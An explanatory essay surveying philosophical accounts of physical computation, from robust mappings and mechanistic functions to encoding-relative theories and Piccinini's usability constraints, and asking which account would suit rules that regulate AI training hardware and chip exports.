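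Limited pancomputationalism isn't a problem for compute rules, because a rule about chips that multiply 16-bit numbers doesn't cover the rock on the stove. Under the causal accounts, an inspector can also find out what a machine computes by varying its inputs and internal states and checking that the right changes follow. These accounts constrain the speed of a computation much more tightly than the simple mapping account did, because a new mapping can't shorten the hour the rock takes to go from Cold to Hot.

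The objection about numbers does apply to hardware. A chip that performs one multiplication also performs many smaller logical operations, and it may be carrying out a small part of one step in a long program. All three descriptions can be true of the same circuit, which is one reason a limit on speed needs a unit such as FLOP/s.

### Robust mappings

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini wanted an account on which most things don't compute at all. In a 2024 book they defended what they call the robust mapping account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it requires three things of a physical system:

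1. The system has physical states, belonging to parts of it, that map to every value of every variable in the computation.
2. If two physical states map to two computational states, the physical change from one to the other maps to the computational change between them.
3. Each physical state that maps to a computational state is exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state itself.

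The third condition is the main reason the rock doesn't implement a NOT gate with feedback. If we know only that the gate is now at 0, we can infer that it will go to 1 next, but not how many cycles it has completed. If we know that the rock's temperature is T+2, we can infer that it has reached its second 0. The temperature carries more information about the run than "0" does, so the mapping isn't robust.

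The same condition excludes the rock with the watch, without referring to separate parts. A reading of 4 shows that the controller has reached Green for the second time, which can't be learned from "Green" alone. The condition also excludes the bead string, which preserves the whole sequence of inputs rather than just the one fact recorded by "Odd". It may exclude the hot rock too. If a rock that has spent five hours on the stove is a little hotter than one that has spent an hour there, its exact temperature contains some of its history. In a digital circuit, by contrast, small differences between two voltages that both mean 1 tend to disappear, because each logic gate pulls slightly high or low voltages back towards the standard levels.

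Anderson and Piccinini use similar reasoning against limited pancomputationalism. Describing even a computer circuit as computing requires ignoring much of what physically happens in it. They argue that a computational description of an ordinary object therefore can't mirror the object's detailed causal structure, though limited pancomputationalists suppose it can.

But the need to ignore physical detail also raises a difficulty for their own account. If Putnam was right that ordinary systems never repeat a total state, the total state of a working laptop is always more informative than its computational state. For instance, its processor heats up during a long job, so the temperature indicates roughly how long the job has been running. The third condition can therefore apply only to selected parts or properties of the laptop, such as the voltages on certain wires. Someone might defend the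 claim that a rock computes in the same way, by leaving out whatever carries the extra information. That seems unlikely to work for the warming rock, because the mapping used only the temperature, which is also what carries the extra information. But a more complicated object would have more properties to choose from, so the account needs criteria for which choices are legitimate.

A critic has also asked what Piccinini's earlier, mechanistic account adds if robust mappings already identify the systems that compute. Anderson and Piccinini answer that their first condition is essentially mechanistic, because it requires distinct physical states for each value of each variable, and that a mechanistic account can incorporate the other conditions. A mapping can't identify a mistake by itself, however robust it is, because it only describes how a system behaves.

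### Mechanisms with the function of computing

A functional mechanism is a system of organised parts that have functions to perform. The digestive system is one, and so is a car engine. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a physical system computes if it is a functional mechanism and one of its functions is to process medium-independent vehicles in accordance with a rule. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, sets out what the terms mean:

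- A vehicle is a physical variable, such as the voltage on a wire, or one of its values.
- A rule is any map from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. The system doesn't need to contain a statement of it.
- A vehicle is medium-independent if the rule responds only to differences along certain dimensions of the vehicle and ignores its other physical properties.

A pocket calculator meets the definition. It is a mechanism that people build for calculating, and its circuits follow rules that depend on differences between two voltage levels, not on the colour or mass of the wires. Engineers could build an equivalent calculator from gears or relays, as long as these had enough distinguishable states and the right organisation.

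The warming rock and hurricanes fail at the first step because they have no parts with functions. A stomach has a function, but digestion isn't medium-independent because it depends on the specific biochemistry of enzymes and organs, as Rescorla explains in *Physical Computation*, a review of Piccinini's 2015 book of that name. The account thus separates computers from stomachs, which the dictionary definitions didn't.

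Medium independence requires more than being able to make something from different materials. Corkscrews can be made from many materials and to many designs, but Piccinini counts them as medium-dependent because a corkscrew has to produce a specific physical effect, pulling out a cork. A multiplication circuit doesn't have to produce any specific physical effect, as long as the right differences in its inputs lead to the right differences in its outputs.

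### Miscomputation

Because it appeals to functions, the mechanistic account can explain miscomputation, which occurs when a system that should carry out one computation fails to do so correctly. Suppose the lamp's switch sticks, so that the third press in 1011 has no effect. The lamp ends up dark, which wrongly indicates an even number of 1s. On a causal account, the lamp went through a series of causes and effects like any other, and we can find some automaton that the series matches. The lamp computed that automaton perfectly. On the mechanistic account, the lamp has the function of switching at every press, and it malfunctioned. (Whether a bedside lamp has the function of checking parity is less clear.)

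The Stanford Encyclopedia regards this as a possible advantage of the mechanistic account, since people who design and use computers work hard to avoid errors. It would also suit a compute rule, because a chip that returns a wrong product once in a billion multiplications would still count as multiplying, and a rule about multiplication would still cover it.

### Maley's dilemma

Maley argues that the mechanistic account can't say which systems are medium-independent without going wrong in one of two ways.

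We could infer the rule a system follows from its observed behaviour, and call the system medium-independent if the rule doesn't depend on most of its physical properties. Defenders of the account seem to reason this way about the brain. Neurons respond to changes in voltage but not to such things as colour, so they process medium-independent vehicles and therefore compute. By the same reasoning, a cylinder lock computes. Its input is the pattern of heights to which the key lifts a row of pins, and its output is locked or unlocked. The lock turns if every pin is at the correct height, whether the key is brass or steel, hot or cold. It clearly has a function, so we can't exclude it for lacking one, as we did the rock. Maley adds that lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches, lifts and pistols would compute too.

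Restricting the account to digital computation doesn't help. Piccinini defines digital computation as processing strings of discrete states in a way that depends on each state's position in the string. Locksmiths cut keys to a fixed set of depths, and the order of the cuts matters, so a lock would count as a digital computer.

The alternative is to start from a definition. Computer scientists define addition or sorting without mentioning any physical material, so anything people build to carry out such a definition is medium-independent. Nobody defined the lock's behaviour this way, so the lock no longer counts as computing. But the brain doesn't count either, because nobody defined what natural systems do. Scientists could stipulate that a neuron follows an abstract rule, but the account was supposed to give them a way to find out whether it does.

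This is a serious problem for an account that has to cover both brains and laptops, but a much less serious one for compute rules. Every accelerator comes with a specification, and Maley himself says that the approach based on definitions works perfectly for artificial computers. A regulator can take that side of the dilemma and give up only on covering brains. Whether a device computes would then depend on what its makers set out to build, and not on the device alone.

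Maley would fix the account by adding representation. Cars contain differential gears that let the wheels on each side turn at different speeds in a bend. Mechanical analogue computers used the same kind of gears to do arithmetic, but in them the rotation of a gear represented a number. Maley concludes that only mechanisms that process representations compute, and he accepts that a machine that merely shuffles meaningless symbols would not be computing. Rescorla thinks such a machine would be computing, and he rejects the view that all computation involves representation, though he also points out that a machine can add numbers only if its states represent numbers.

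### Where functions come from

The mechanistic account relies on functions to exclude rocks, so it needs to say which things have functions. Maley distinguishes two kinds. A causal-role function is whatever a part contributes to the behaviour of the whole. The pigment in an iris has the causal-role function of making the eye green, although green eyes serve no purpose. A teleological function is a purpose, as pumping blood is for the heart. Piccinini needs the teleological kind to exclude cases such as rain collecting in a pothole. The pothole may well follow a medium-independent rule, since the depth of the water depends on how much rain fell and not on the colour of the road, so the account can exclude it only because it has no purpose.

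Philosophers disagree about what gives a thing a purpose, and Maley doesn't try to settle the question. The purpose of manufactured hardware could most obviously come from its designers or its users, but their intentions can differ. For example, companies designed graphics processors to draw images, and researchers later used them to train AI models. If the designers' intentions determine a chip's function, a manufacturer could exempt a chip from a rule about AI hardware by stating that it was designed for games. If the users' intentions determine it, a new accelerator has no function until somebody decides what to run on it. A regulator could avoid both problems by considering only what the chip's parts can do, but that would mean relying on causal-role functions, which potholes also have.

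## Computation relative to a user's encoding and decoding

Designers and users can disagree about what a chip is for, and also about what a single circuit on it computes. An example is the AND circuit mentioned earlier, whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
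| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The voltages are the same either way. *When does a control system compute?* makes the same point about an ordinary switch, whose "up" position can equally stand for 0 or 1.

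Searle concluded from the arbitrariness of symbols that people assign computation to objects rather than discover it in them. Others accept that someone has to choose an encoding, but think that once it is chosen, there is a fact about what the gate computes.

### The semantic account

On the semantic account, a system computes by processing representations, and what its states represent helps determine which computation it performs. Shagrir and Sprevak both defend views of this kind. The gate computes AND if its high voltage represents 1, and OR if its high voltage represents 0. If the voltages represent nothing, it doesn't compute at all. Fletcher (2018), in *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, quotes Piccinini's summary of the view, which is that a calculator's states would be different computational states if they represented different numbers.

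One might reply that AND and OR are the same pattern with the labels swapped, so the gate performs one computation that has two names. Shagrir has a harder case for this reply, a gate with three voltage levels that can compute either AND or OR without any labels being swapped. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium for every other combination. High always means 1 and low always means 0, but the user has to decide what medium means. If medium means 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If medium means 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR.

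Chalmers can answer that the gate implements both functions and that people choose which one to talk about. Piccinini would look at the machine around the gate. Suppose the output goes to a motor that starts on a high voltage and stays off on a medium or low one. In that machine medium works like low, so the gate serves as an AND gate. An engineer could establish this with a voltmeter, without knowing what any voltage represents. This seems right for gates in the middle of a machine, but it helps less at the edge, where the last voltage lights a display and somebody has to know what the display means.

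Compute rules depend heavily on whether a computation is defined by its mathematical content alone or also by what its numbers represent. A chip may multiply the same two numbers for a weather forecast and for an AI model. If only the mathematical content counts, the chip performed the same computation twice. If what the numbers represent also counts, it performed two different computations, and an inspector would have to find out what the data represented to tell them apart.

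### Abstraction/representation theory

Horsman and colleagues wanted a way to decide whether unusual devices, such as chemical and quantum ones, compute. In their abstraction/representation theory, computing means using a physical object to find the result of a calculation without doing the calculation. The calculation can be any series of mathematical or logical steps.

The theory starts from the representation relation, which links a physical object to an abstract description of it. Physicists rely on this relation whenever they use an equation to describe an electron. One object can have several descriptions. For instance, a rubidium atom can be described as a quantum bit or as a system with many energy levels. Horsman (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing*, stresses that the relation isn't a mathematical function, because it starts from the object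 itself rather than a description of it.

A description is only useful if it keeps up with the object as the object changes. Let p be the physical state of a device at the start, H the physical change it undergoes, R the representation relation, and C the calculation that is supposed to match the change. The description is faithful if

R(H(p)) ≈ C(R(p)).

On the left of the ≈ sign, we let the device run and then describe the result. On the right, we describe the starting state and then calculate. Horsman and colleagues draw these as two routes around a square, with physical states along the bottom and abstract ones along the top. The diagram commutes if both routes lead to the same abstract state. The ≈ sign allows a difference of up to ε, a tolerance that depends on the purpose. For example, a student measuring well-known energy levels for an assignment can accept a bigger error than a team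 looking for a new particle.

For the sum 01 + 10, the square looks like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 01 and 10 | 11 |
| Physical | low, high in one register; high, low in another | high, high in the register for the result |

A person can do the sum on paper without leaving the top row. With the machine, the user goes down to the physical row by encoding 01 and 10 as voltages, the circuit moves across that row by changing the voltages, and the user goes back up by decoding the result as 11. Horsman and colleagues call this the compute cycle.

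People rarely begin with binary numbers, so they often have to restate their problem before encoding it. Six friends splitting a £50 restaurant bill have to turn their problem into 50 ÷ 6 before they can press the keys. Designers also break the division down into simpler operations that the hardware can perform. How far they break it down depends on the hardware, since one machine may have a circuit for decimal addition while another needs a program to do it.

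Going down to the physical row is harder than going up. We can describe any physical object somehow, but plenty of descriptions fit no object at all. For example, nobody can build a Turing machine with an infinite tape. To encode 01, the user needs a physical state that will count as 01 and that the circuit will treat as 01. She can only be confident of finding one if somebody already understands the device. Horsman and colleagues therefore require four things before a system can serve as a computer:

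- a theory of the device that people have tested in relevant conditions and trust
- a representation that works for both encoding and decoding
- at least one basic operation that turns input states into output states
- commuting diagrams for the operations in question.

### Testing a device and using it

An engineer testing a new adder enters 01 and 10, already knowing that the sum is 11, and checks whether the machine outputs 11. She is comparing the two routes around the square. After enough tests, a user can enter two numbers whose sum he doesn't know and accept the machine's output. On this theory only the user is computing, even though the voltages could change in exactly the same way on both occasions.

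If the two routes give different results in an experiment, the scientist treats the mismatch as evidence against the theory and looks for a better description of the object. An engineer treats the same mismatch as a fault in the device, and repairs or redesigns it. A person who is computing trusts the device to give the result that the calculation would have given, so she never compares the two.

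This trust can be misplaced. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, but a cable connected in an unexpected way had produced wrong arrival times. They should have doubted their theory of the apparatus rather than the theory of relativity. Soap films raise a similar problem. A film stretched between pegs can settle into a network that isn't the shortest one joining them, although people often describe it as computing the shortest. Someone who doesn't already know the answer therefore can't rely on the film to give it.

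Horsman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to someone who lets a stone sit for a while, measures it and then announces which calculation it performed. If the person needs the stone's final state to decide what it was calculating, they haven't used the stone to predict anything. Copeland similarly objected to labels assigned after the fact. Timing matters on this view because computing is something a user does with an object, and nobody can use a mapping they don't have yet. If computing only required that a mapping exist, it would be hard to see why timing should matter.

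The theory is poorly suited to a rule that covers any chip that is computing. A new cluster performs as many multiplications per second during its test run as it will a month later, when customers depend on the results. A regulator who cares about what the cluster could do has no reason to wait until somebody trusts it before applying the rule.

### Who or what can be the user

According to Horsman and colleagues, a physical system that changes state without encoding and decoding is not computing. Computing therefore requires something that encodes and decodes, which they call the computational entity (in later work, the representational entity). Earlier sections call it the user.

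Horsman and colleagues argue that this dependence on a user doesn't make computing subjective. They say it is a fact whether a student is sitting at a calculator, and anyone watching can test the hypothesis that she is entering problems and reading off answers. If two observers disagree, at least one is wrong. If a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation, the cat isn't calculating anything, because it can't encode or decode differential equations.

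The user doesn't have to be a person. An AI system that operated a calculator would be its user. People can also take part in a computation without being the user. Before electronic computers, organisations employed groups of people, called computers, to do small repetitive pieces of arithmetic. In this theory they were part of the machine, because they didn't set the problem or interpret the final result.

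Horsman and colleagues compare a machine whose user disappears before reading the output to Egyptian hieroglyphs in the period when nobody could read them. An inscription was potentially a communication, but it didn't communicate anything until scholars deciphered the script. Likewise, a machine whose output nobody decodes is only potentially a computer. Applied strictly to AI, this view would mean that a company that trained a model for three months and then deleted it unread had not computed. The company could reply that the cluster's own software was reading intermediate results all along, since the theory allows one machine to be the user of another. But no regulator would want a training total to depend on whether that reply succeeds. It is much simpler to count the operations whether or not anybody reads the output.

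*When does a control system compute?* extends the idea of a user to parts of a machine. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a coil made of two metals that expand by different amounts. As the room cools, the coil unwinds until its end touches a contact and switches on the heater. On this analysis, the heater is the user because it supplies a temperature, the coil computes whether the room is too cold, and the heater responds to the result. The same analysis applies to the centrifugal governor, a pair of spinning balls that regulates the steam in an engine. Some philosophers had used the governor as their standard example of a system that behaves in complex ways without computing.

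It is odd to call a heater a user. *When does a control system compute?* makes this more plausible by treating the heater as a stand-in for the engineer who designed and calibrated the system. But then whether the heater counts as a user depends largely on the engineer's purposes. Without those purposes, it would be difficult to say why the heater uses the thermostat while a puddle doesn't use the rain.

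### Objections to the theory

Fletcher thinks the theory doesn't define a user precisely enough. Horsman and colleagues say we can observe whether a student is encoding and decoding, but we can do so only because we make sensible assumptions about what students intend. They give no general method for finding out whether something is a user, or which theory of the device it relies on. They also require the user to have confidence in that theory, and it is unclear what confidence would mean for a bacterium, another of their proposed users. They don't say how to choose the tolerance ε either.

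Because of this looseness, a rock again qualifies as a computer. Suppose the rock is its own user. If it has enough possible states, then for any function, some encoding will match the rock's changes to that function, and nothing in the theory excludes that encoding. Fletcher argues that the same problem arises even with a human user. A person could describe a rock using sound physics and then choose an encoding that makes its next state represent the answer to her question.

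In *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018) argue that in such cases, whoever matched the rock's states to the answers did all the computing. Fletcher finds this intuitively right but says that no rule in the theory supports it. We might add a rule that counts the work of setting up the encoding as part of the computation. However, engineers use computers to design computers, so we would need to specify how far back to count.

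Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, also warn that the theory could end up with the same problem as Putnam's mappings. They propose defining a physical computation as a pair of translations, one from physical processes to programs and one from programs to physical processes. The translations must preserve the order in which processes follow one another, and each must undo the other. Taken literally, this is too strict for real hardware, because a slightly high voltage and a very high one both translate to 1, and translating 1 back can't recover the original voltage. Dehghani and Caterina allow a looser pairing, so that more systems can count as computers. They also suggest that the range of programs a system can represent shows how much computation it is capable of. That would measure variety, not speed, so it couldn't replace FLOP/s.

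Fletcher's own remedy is to require that the user be an agent, meaning something that can understand the abstract problem and its encoding, measure what the device did, and gather evidence about whether the theory of the device is correct. Humans have these abilities, rocks don't, and Fletcher leaves the cases in between to researchers who study animal minds and artificial intelligence. A thermostat's heater would presumably not qualify, although the engineer who installed it could still count as the user.

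Neal Anderson, who developed the robust mapping account with Piccinini, goes further in his 2019 account of instrumental computation, which requires agents with goals who use a physical system as a means to an end. Horsman and colleagues explicitly don't require any intention to compute. The two views differ on the heater, which receives a signal and acts on it but isn't trying to find anything out.

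People's goals explain well why they buy computers, and governments care about those goals too, but an owner can conceal a goal or change it without altering the hardware. A customs officer inspecting a crate of accelerators has no user to ask about their goals, and the goals that matter may belong to whoever buys the chips next year.

### One system, many computations

Constructed computers, in Wolpert and Korbel's sense, avoid some of these difficulties because somebody settled their decoding in advance, which nobody did for non-constructed computers such as cells. They give the example of an alien computer found with its instruction manual. No human built it, but its finders would know the correct decoding in advance from the manual. For Wolpert and Korbel's purposes, the decoding has to be known, but it can come from a manual or an engineer.

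They also argue that many systems can perform infinitely many different computations, depending on the decoding. Their proof sketch relies on the universal Turing machine, which takes two things as its input, a program and some data for the program to work on. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some physical systems can imitate a universal machine. One set of their states stands for all the pairs of program and data, and another set stands for all the outputs.
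2. Choose any program, for example one that sorts lists. Ignore every starting state except those that stand for this program paired with some data.
3. Relabel each of the remaining states with its data alone.
4. Under the new labels, the system takes in a list and ends in a state that stands for the sorted list. It is now a sorting machine.
5. The same steps work for every other program, and there are infinitely many programs.

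Each program uses a different set of starting states, so the proof doesn't show that a single run of the system is both a sort and a chess game. Similarly, a laptop can run a spreadsheet or a game depending on the state somebody puts it in. (Wolpert and Korbel say that many systems that are not universal also allow many decodings, and cite other work for this.) By contrast, a single run of the AND/OR gate has two readings.

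Horsman describes another way for one event to belong to two computations. In the online project Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort pictures of galaxies into types, and software combines their answers. When a volunteer classifies a picture, she completes a small computation and also carries out one step of a larger one that neither she nor the software could perform alone.

Wolpert and Korbel add that researchers usually require, without saying so, that the encoding and decoding do no serious computing. Without some condition of this kind, the rock that answers sums would again count as a computer.

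### From relative to arbitrary

What a device computes can depend on a person's choice of encoding without being simply up to that person. Similarly, the number we give for a plank's length depends on whether we use metres or feet, both of which people invented. But once we have chosen metres, nobody can decide that a two-metre plank is three metres long.

An encoding leaves the user little freedom over what the gate computes. There are sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. Suppose the user can decide separately for each of the three wires whether high means 1 or 0, and then has to keep to that decision. She has eight possible encodings, and the gate computes a different function under each, including AND and OR. None of these encodings makes it compute any of the other eight functions, which include parity.

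The machine that added 01 and 10 also computes a different function if we read high as 0 and low as 1 throughout. The same voltages then represent the inputs 10 and 01 and the output 00. Under this encoding, the machine always gives the sum of its inputs plus one, keeping only the last two binary digits. Here, two plus one plus one is four, or 100 in binary, so the output is 00. The new function is closely related to addition, and swapping high and low throughout cannot make the machine multiply.

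Some limits don't depend on the encoding. Horsman and colleagues point out that a machine with a million bytes of memory can't store an arbitrary billion-digit number, whatever its states stand for.

Chip manufacturers publish their encodings because customers couldn't use the chips without them. A chip's documentation specifies which voltages count as 1 and 0 and the formats in which the chip stores numbers. Once these are fixed, whether the chip gives the right answers is a matter of fact. For example, users found that the floating-point unit of Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong, and Intel could not make those answers correct by reinterpreting the outputs.

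Floating-point numbers, on which compute rules rely, also depend on an encoding. In the standard 32-bit format, the number 1.0 is a certain string of 32 binary digits. Read as an ordinary whole number, the same string means 1,065,353,216. Nothing in the string shows which reading is right. But given two copies of it, a floating-point adder puts out the string for 2.0, while a whole-number adder puts out the string for 2,130,706,432. An inspector who knows both formats can tell from the output which kind of adder she has. A chip's designers choose the format, but the strings a given circuit puts out don't depend on that choice.

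A dishonest manufacturer could still evade a rule that relied only on the declared encoding. It could publish an unusual encoding under which its accelerator performs some unregulated operation, while its customers keep using the standard format to multiply. The rule should instead cover any chip that a customer could use for the regulated operation under some encoding. It also needs a test of which encodings a customer could really use, because the rock would qualify again if every encoding counted. Piccinini's usability constraints are an attempt at such a test.

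## Usable inputs and outputs as a test

Piccinini first proposed the usability constraints to answer the question of whether any physical device could compute something that a Turing machine can't. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011), he argued that the question should cover only processes that a user with finite abilities could exploit. The argument goes back to a talk he gave in 2005, which he mentions in a blog post, *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*.

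### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical versions

An effective procedure is a finite list of clear instructions for turning some symbols into others, such as the instructions for long division. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing arrived at separately in 1936, a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could compute by following an effective procedure. Nobody has found a counterexample. Some problems can't be solved by any Turing machine. One is the halting problem, which is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

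According to the bold physical thesis, a Turing machine can compute any physical process. Piccinini thinks this version is far too easy to refute. Most physical theories treat position as a continuous quantity, so an object's exact position is almost certainly a number whose endless digits no Turing machine could generate. A ball rolling across a table therefore moves from one uncomputable position to another, which a Turing machine cannot do, but nobody could use the ball to solve the halting problem. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, reply that this argument refutes only Piccinini's wording of the bold thesis. They define the thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy, and regard its truth as an open empirical question.

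The modest physical thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. The ball refutes this only if rolling counts as computing, so assessing the thesis requires a criterion for which processes count. Under Piccinini's usability constraint, a process counts only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the desired values of a function. In the comments under his blog post *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation*, he explains that someone must have specified the function, such as addition, independently of running the process.

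### The six constraints

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes six more specific constraints from Piccinini's 2015 book, without claiming that the list is complete.

1. Users must be able to read the inputs and outputs without error. The Encyclopedia infers that these presumably have to be strings of discrete states, like the digits on a calculator's display. The exact length of a throw fails. As Schmitz, in *On Epistemically Useful Physical Computation*, points out, someone might throw a ball an uncomputable distance, but he couldn't read that distance off.
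2. A fixed rule must link the outputs to the inputs, and someone must be able to state it without referring to the process. The rule tells the user what she will learn. A fortune teller who looks at the tea leaves before deciding which question they answer has no such rule.
3. Users must be able to repeat the process, so that they can get the same result again and check it. A landslide that happens to sort boulders by size fails, because nobody can put the hillside back.
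4. The user must be able to set the system to whichever input she chooses. The planets fail. Astronomers can measure their positions and have a rule for predicting next year's, but they can't move Mars to find out where it would go from somewhere else.
5. Someone must be able to build the system. An accelerating Turing machine would take one second over its first step, half a second over its second and a quarter over its third, so it would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by running any program for two seconds and checking whether it had stopped. There is no evidence that anyone could build one. In one proposal a machine keeps building smaller and faster copies of itself, but the copies can't go on shrinking in a world made of atoms.
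6. The system must not break down before it finishes. In theory, a user near a huge rotating black hole could live through a finite time while a computer on another path ran forever. She would write down "never stops" and correct it only if the computer signalled that the program had stopped. The Encyclopedia reports the objection that a machine that needs unlimited matter and runs forever will malfunction with probability 1.

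Constructibility and reliability have a different role from the other criteria. The Encyclopedia classes an accelerating Turing machine as usable but purely notional, because it would serve a user well if it existed. A process with no readable output or no independent rule isn't usable even in principle.

Piccinini's 2011 article also requires a process to run without anyone's intuition, ingenuity or guesses, and without redesign for each new input.

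The constraints explain why nobody could use Putnam's mapping as an encoding, even if it exists. His construction works because an ordinary system never returns to an earlier total state, which also means that nobody can run the mapped process again or set the rock to one of the mapped states to see what follows.

### Four cases

Suppose someone wants to use the warming rock as a NOT gate with feedback. She can set its starting temperature in an oven and read its temperature with a thermometer. But the later readings depend on the weather, so no fixed rule links them to the temperature she chose. The same starting temperature leads to different readings on a cloudy morning and a sunny one.

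A detector next to a radioactive sample can write a 1 if at least one atom decays during a fixed interval and a 0 if none does. Anyone can read the digits, but the device takes no input. According to the Encyclopedia, random processes of this kind fail because they have no independent rule and nobody can repeat or set them.

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. On each of its two scales, the distance from 1 to any other number is proportional to that number's logarithm. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides the 1 on the first scale to the 2 on the second, then reads the number on the second scale opposite the 3 on the first. That number is 6, or very close to it, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product.

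A working graphics processor takes strings of digits from a program and returns other strings according to documented rules. It may fall slightly short on repeatability because floating-point hardware rounds its results, so the order of additions can matter. If we round to three significant digits after each addition, 1000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1000 when we add from left to right, since 1004 rounds to 1000 both times. It comes to 1010 when we add the 4s first, since 1008 rounds to 1010. A processor that splits a long sum among many circuits may not always combine the parts in the same order, so two identical training runs can produce slightly different models. Each addition is still repeatable, and programmers can fix the order when they need identical results.

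| | Warming rock | Radioactive source | Slide rule | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable inputs and outputs | to the nearest degree | outputs only | approximately | yes |
| Independent rule | no | no | yes | yes |
| Repeatable | no | no | approximately | yes |
| Settable | starting temperature only | no | yes | yes |
| Constructible | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reliable | yes | yes | yes | yes |
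| Verdict | unusable | unusable | depends on "readable" | usable |
| Basis for the verdict | inferred from the constraints | Stanford Encyclopedia | inferred from the constraints | inferred from the constraints |

The inference about the graphics processor is short because the Encyclopedia treats ordinary digital computers and their circuits as the standard examples of physical computation.

### Random sources

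If the radioactive source computed its string of digits, it would refute the modest thesis. There are only as many Turing machines as whole numbers, and far more infinite strings of digits, so an endless random string would almost certainly be uncomputable. Turing noted in 1950 that a machine with a random element can do more than a Turing machine. The Encyclopedia argues that doing more isn't the same as computing more, because nobody can use a random process to find the values of a function they have chosen.

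Franchette (2015), in *Should Computability Be Epistemic?*, argues that the constraints shouldn't exclude random processes. He discusses Quantis, a commercial device that sends photons one at a time at a half-transparent mirror and records a 0 or a 1 depending on whether each photon passes through or bounces off. Franchette thinks we can state in advance the rule that each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But this rule describes a type of device and doesn't specify a function. Two copies of Quantis would fit the rule equally well while producing different strings, and a user couldn't tell whether any given digit was correct.

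Piccinini complained that a user who wants the hundredth random digit can only wait for it. Franchette answers that a computer may also have to work through the first 99 Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, to reach the hundredth. He is right that waiting isn't the problem, but the two cases still differ because the hundredth Fibonacci number is always the same, while a second run of the random process may well give a different hundredth digit.

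Franchette accepts that random processes aren't repeatable but denies that repeatability should matter, because recording devices can preserve the digits for people who weren't there, and an ordinary computation might also be unrepeatable if it used up resources that nobody could collect again. Recordings let people share a result, but they don't help anyone check that it is correct. A different machine could check the unrepeatable computation, given enough resources, because the computation follows a rule that is independent of the first machine. A random source has no such rule, so a faulty one may produce too many 1s, but none of its digits is wrong. The lack of a rule therefore seems to be the main reason why a random source doesn't compute.

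A random source can still be part of a computer. The Encyclopedia notes that important computing techniques rely on random choices at some stage. Copeland thinks a digital computer with a random element would refute the modest thesis if it could run without limit, but Shagrir denies that it would be computing the random digits. Compute rules don't need to settle this disagreement, because a chip that draws random numbers while training a model then does ordinary arithmetic with them.

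### Usability and function

The rock on the hot stove meets all six constraints. Its user can state the rule in advance, choose between the stove and the bucket of water, tell from the rock's temperature an hour later which she chose, and repeat the process as often as she likes. The rock is a very slow one-bit memory. The rock with the wristwatch also meets the constraints if its user carries the table that translates readings into traffic lights, since none of them limits how much work she does to decode the output. So the usability test excludes the computations that Putnam's mapping attributes to a rock, but it still allows some simpler ones.

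Nicholas Denyer, commenting on Piccinini's blog post *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, suggested counting a system as computing whenever people can use it to compute. Piccinini agreed, and replied that his mechanistic account already requires usability. It defines computing systems as mechanisms with the function of computing. He understands functions as contributions to the goals of organisms, and a process can't contribute to one unless it is usable. On this account, usability is necessary for computing but not sufficient. The rock on the stove is usable, but nobody has given it the function of storing information, so the account excludes it.

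Usability has a smaller role in *The Physical Signature of Computation*, which Piccinini later wrote with Anderson. According to Kersten's (2026) review of the book, Anderson and Piccinini count a system as a computing system if it meets the conditions for a robust mapping. If an agent can also use the system for a computational purpose, they describe it as "strong" rather than just "robust". Electronic digital computers qualify as strong. Schmitz similarly distinguishes usable physical computations from physical computations in general. Compute rules only need to consider the usable ones, because nobody can train an AI model on an unusable machine.

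### Usable by whom

A device may be usable in principle, usable with present engineering, or usable by its owner. According to Copeland and Shagrir, the mathematician István Németi and his colleagues suggest that humans might one day build a computer that exploits a black hole. Such a machine might be usable in principle, but not with present engineering. A standard accelerator is usable with present engineering, but an owner who has no software for it or can't supply enough electricity can't use it.

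For an export control, usability in principle is too broad a test, because even a bare silicon wafer could in principle be made into a chip. Testing whether the owner can use the hardware would miss accelerators whose buyers can't program them, though those buyers could hire someone who can or resell the chips. A better standard comes from Piccinini's account of repeatability, which, in a passage Franchette quotes, requires that "any competent observer" who wants the results could in principle repeat the process. A regulator could similarly ask what a competent engineer could do with the chip using existing tools.

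Whether a chip passes this test could change over time even if the chip didn't. New software might make it practical to train models on a chip that nobody could use that way a year earlier. A rule based on usability would therefore need regular review, or a measure that depends only on the hardware.

### Usable but not in use

The constraints apply to processes, and a chip that is switched off isn't carrying out any. But they require only that someone could use the process, so we can extend them to devices by counting a device as computing hardware if a competent user could start a usable process in it. An accelerator in a shipping crate would qualify, which makes the test more suitable for export controls than abstraction/representation theory, under which a system computes only if someone actually encodes its inputs and decodes its outputs.

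A locked chip is harder to classify. Suppose a manufacturer sells an accelerator that runs only after it receives a secret code. Anyone with the code can use it, and so can anyone able to defeat the lock. If the manufacturer instead destroys the multiplying circuits before the sale, nobody can use the chip to multiply. Many restrictions might fall between these two cases, such as a speed-limiting setting that a skilled buyer might reverse. Regulators would have to estimate how difficult and expensive doing so would be.

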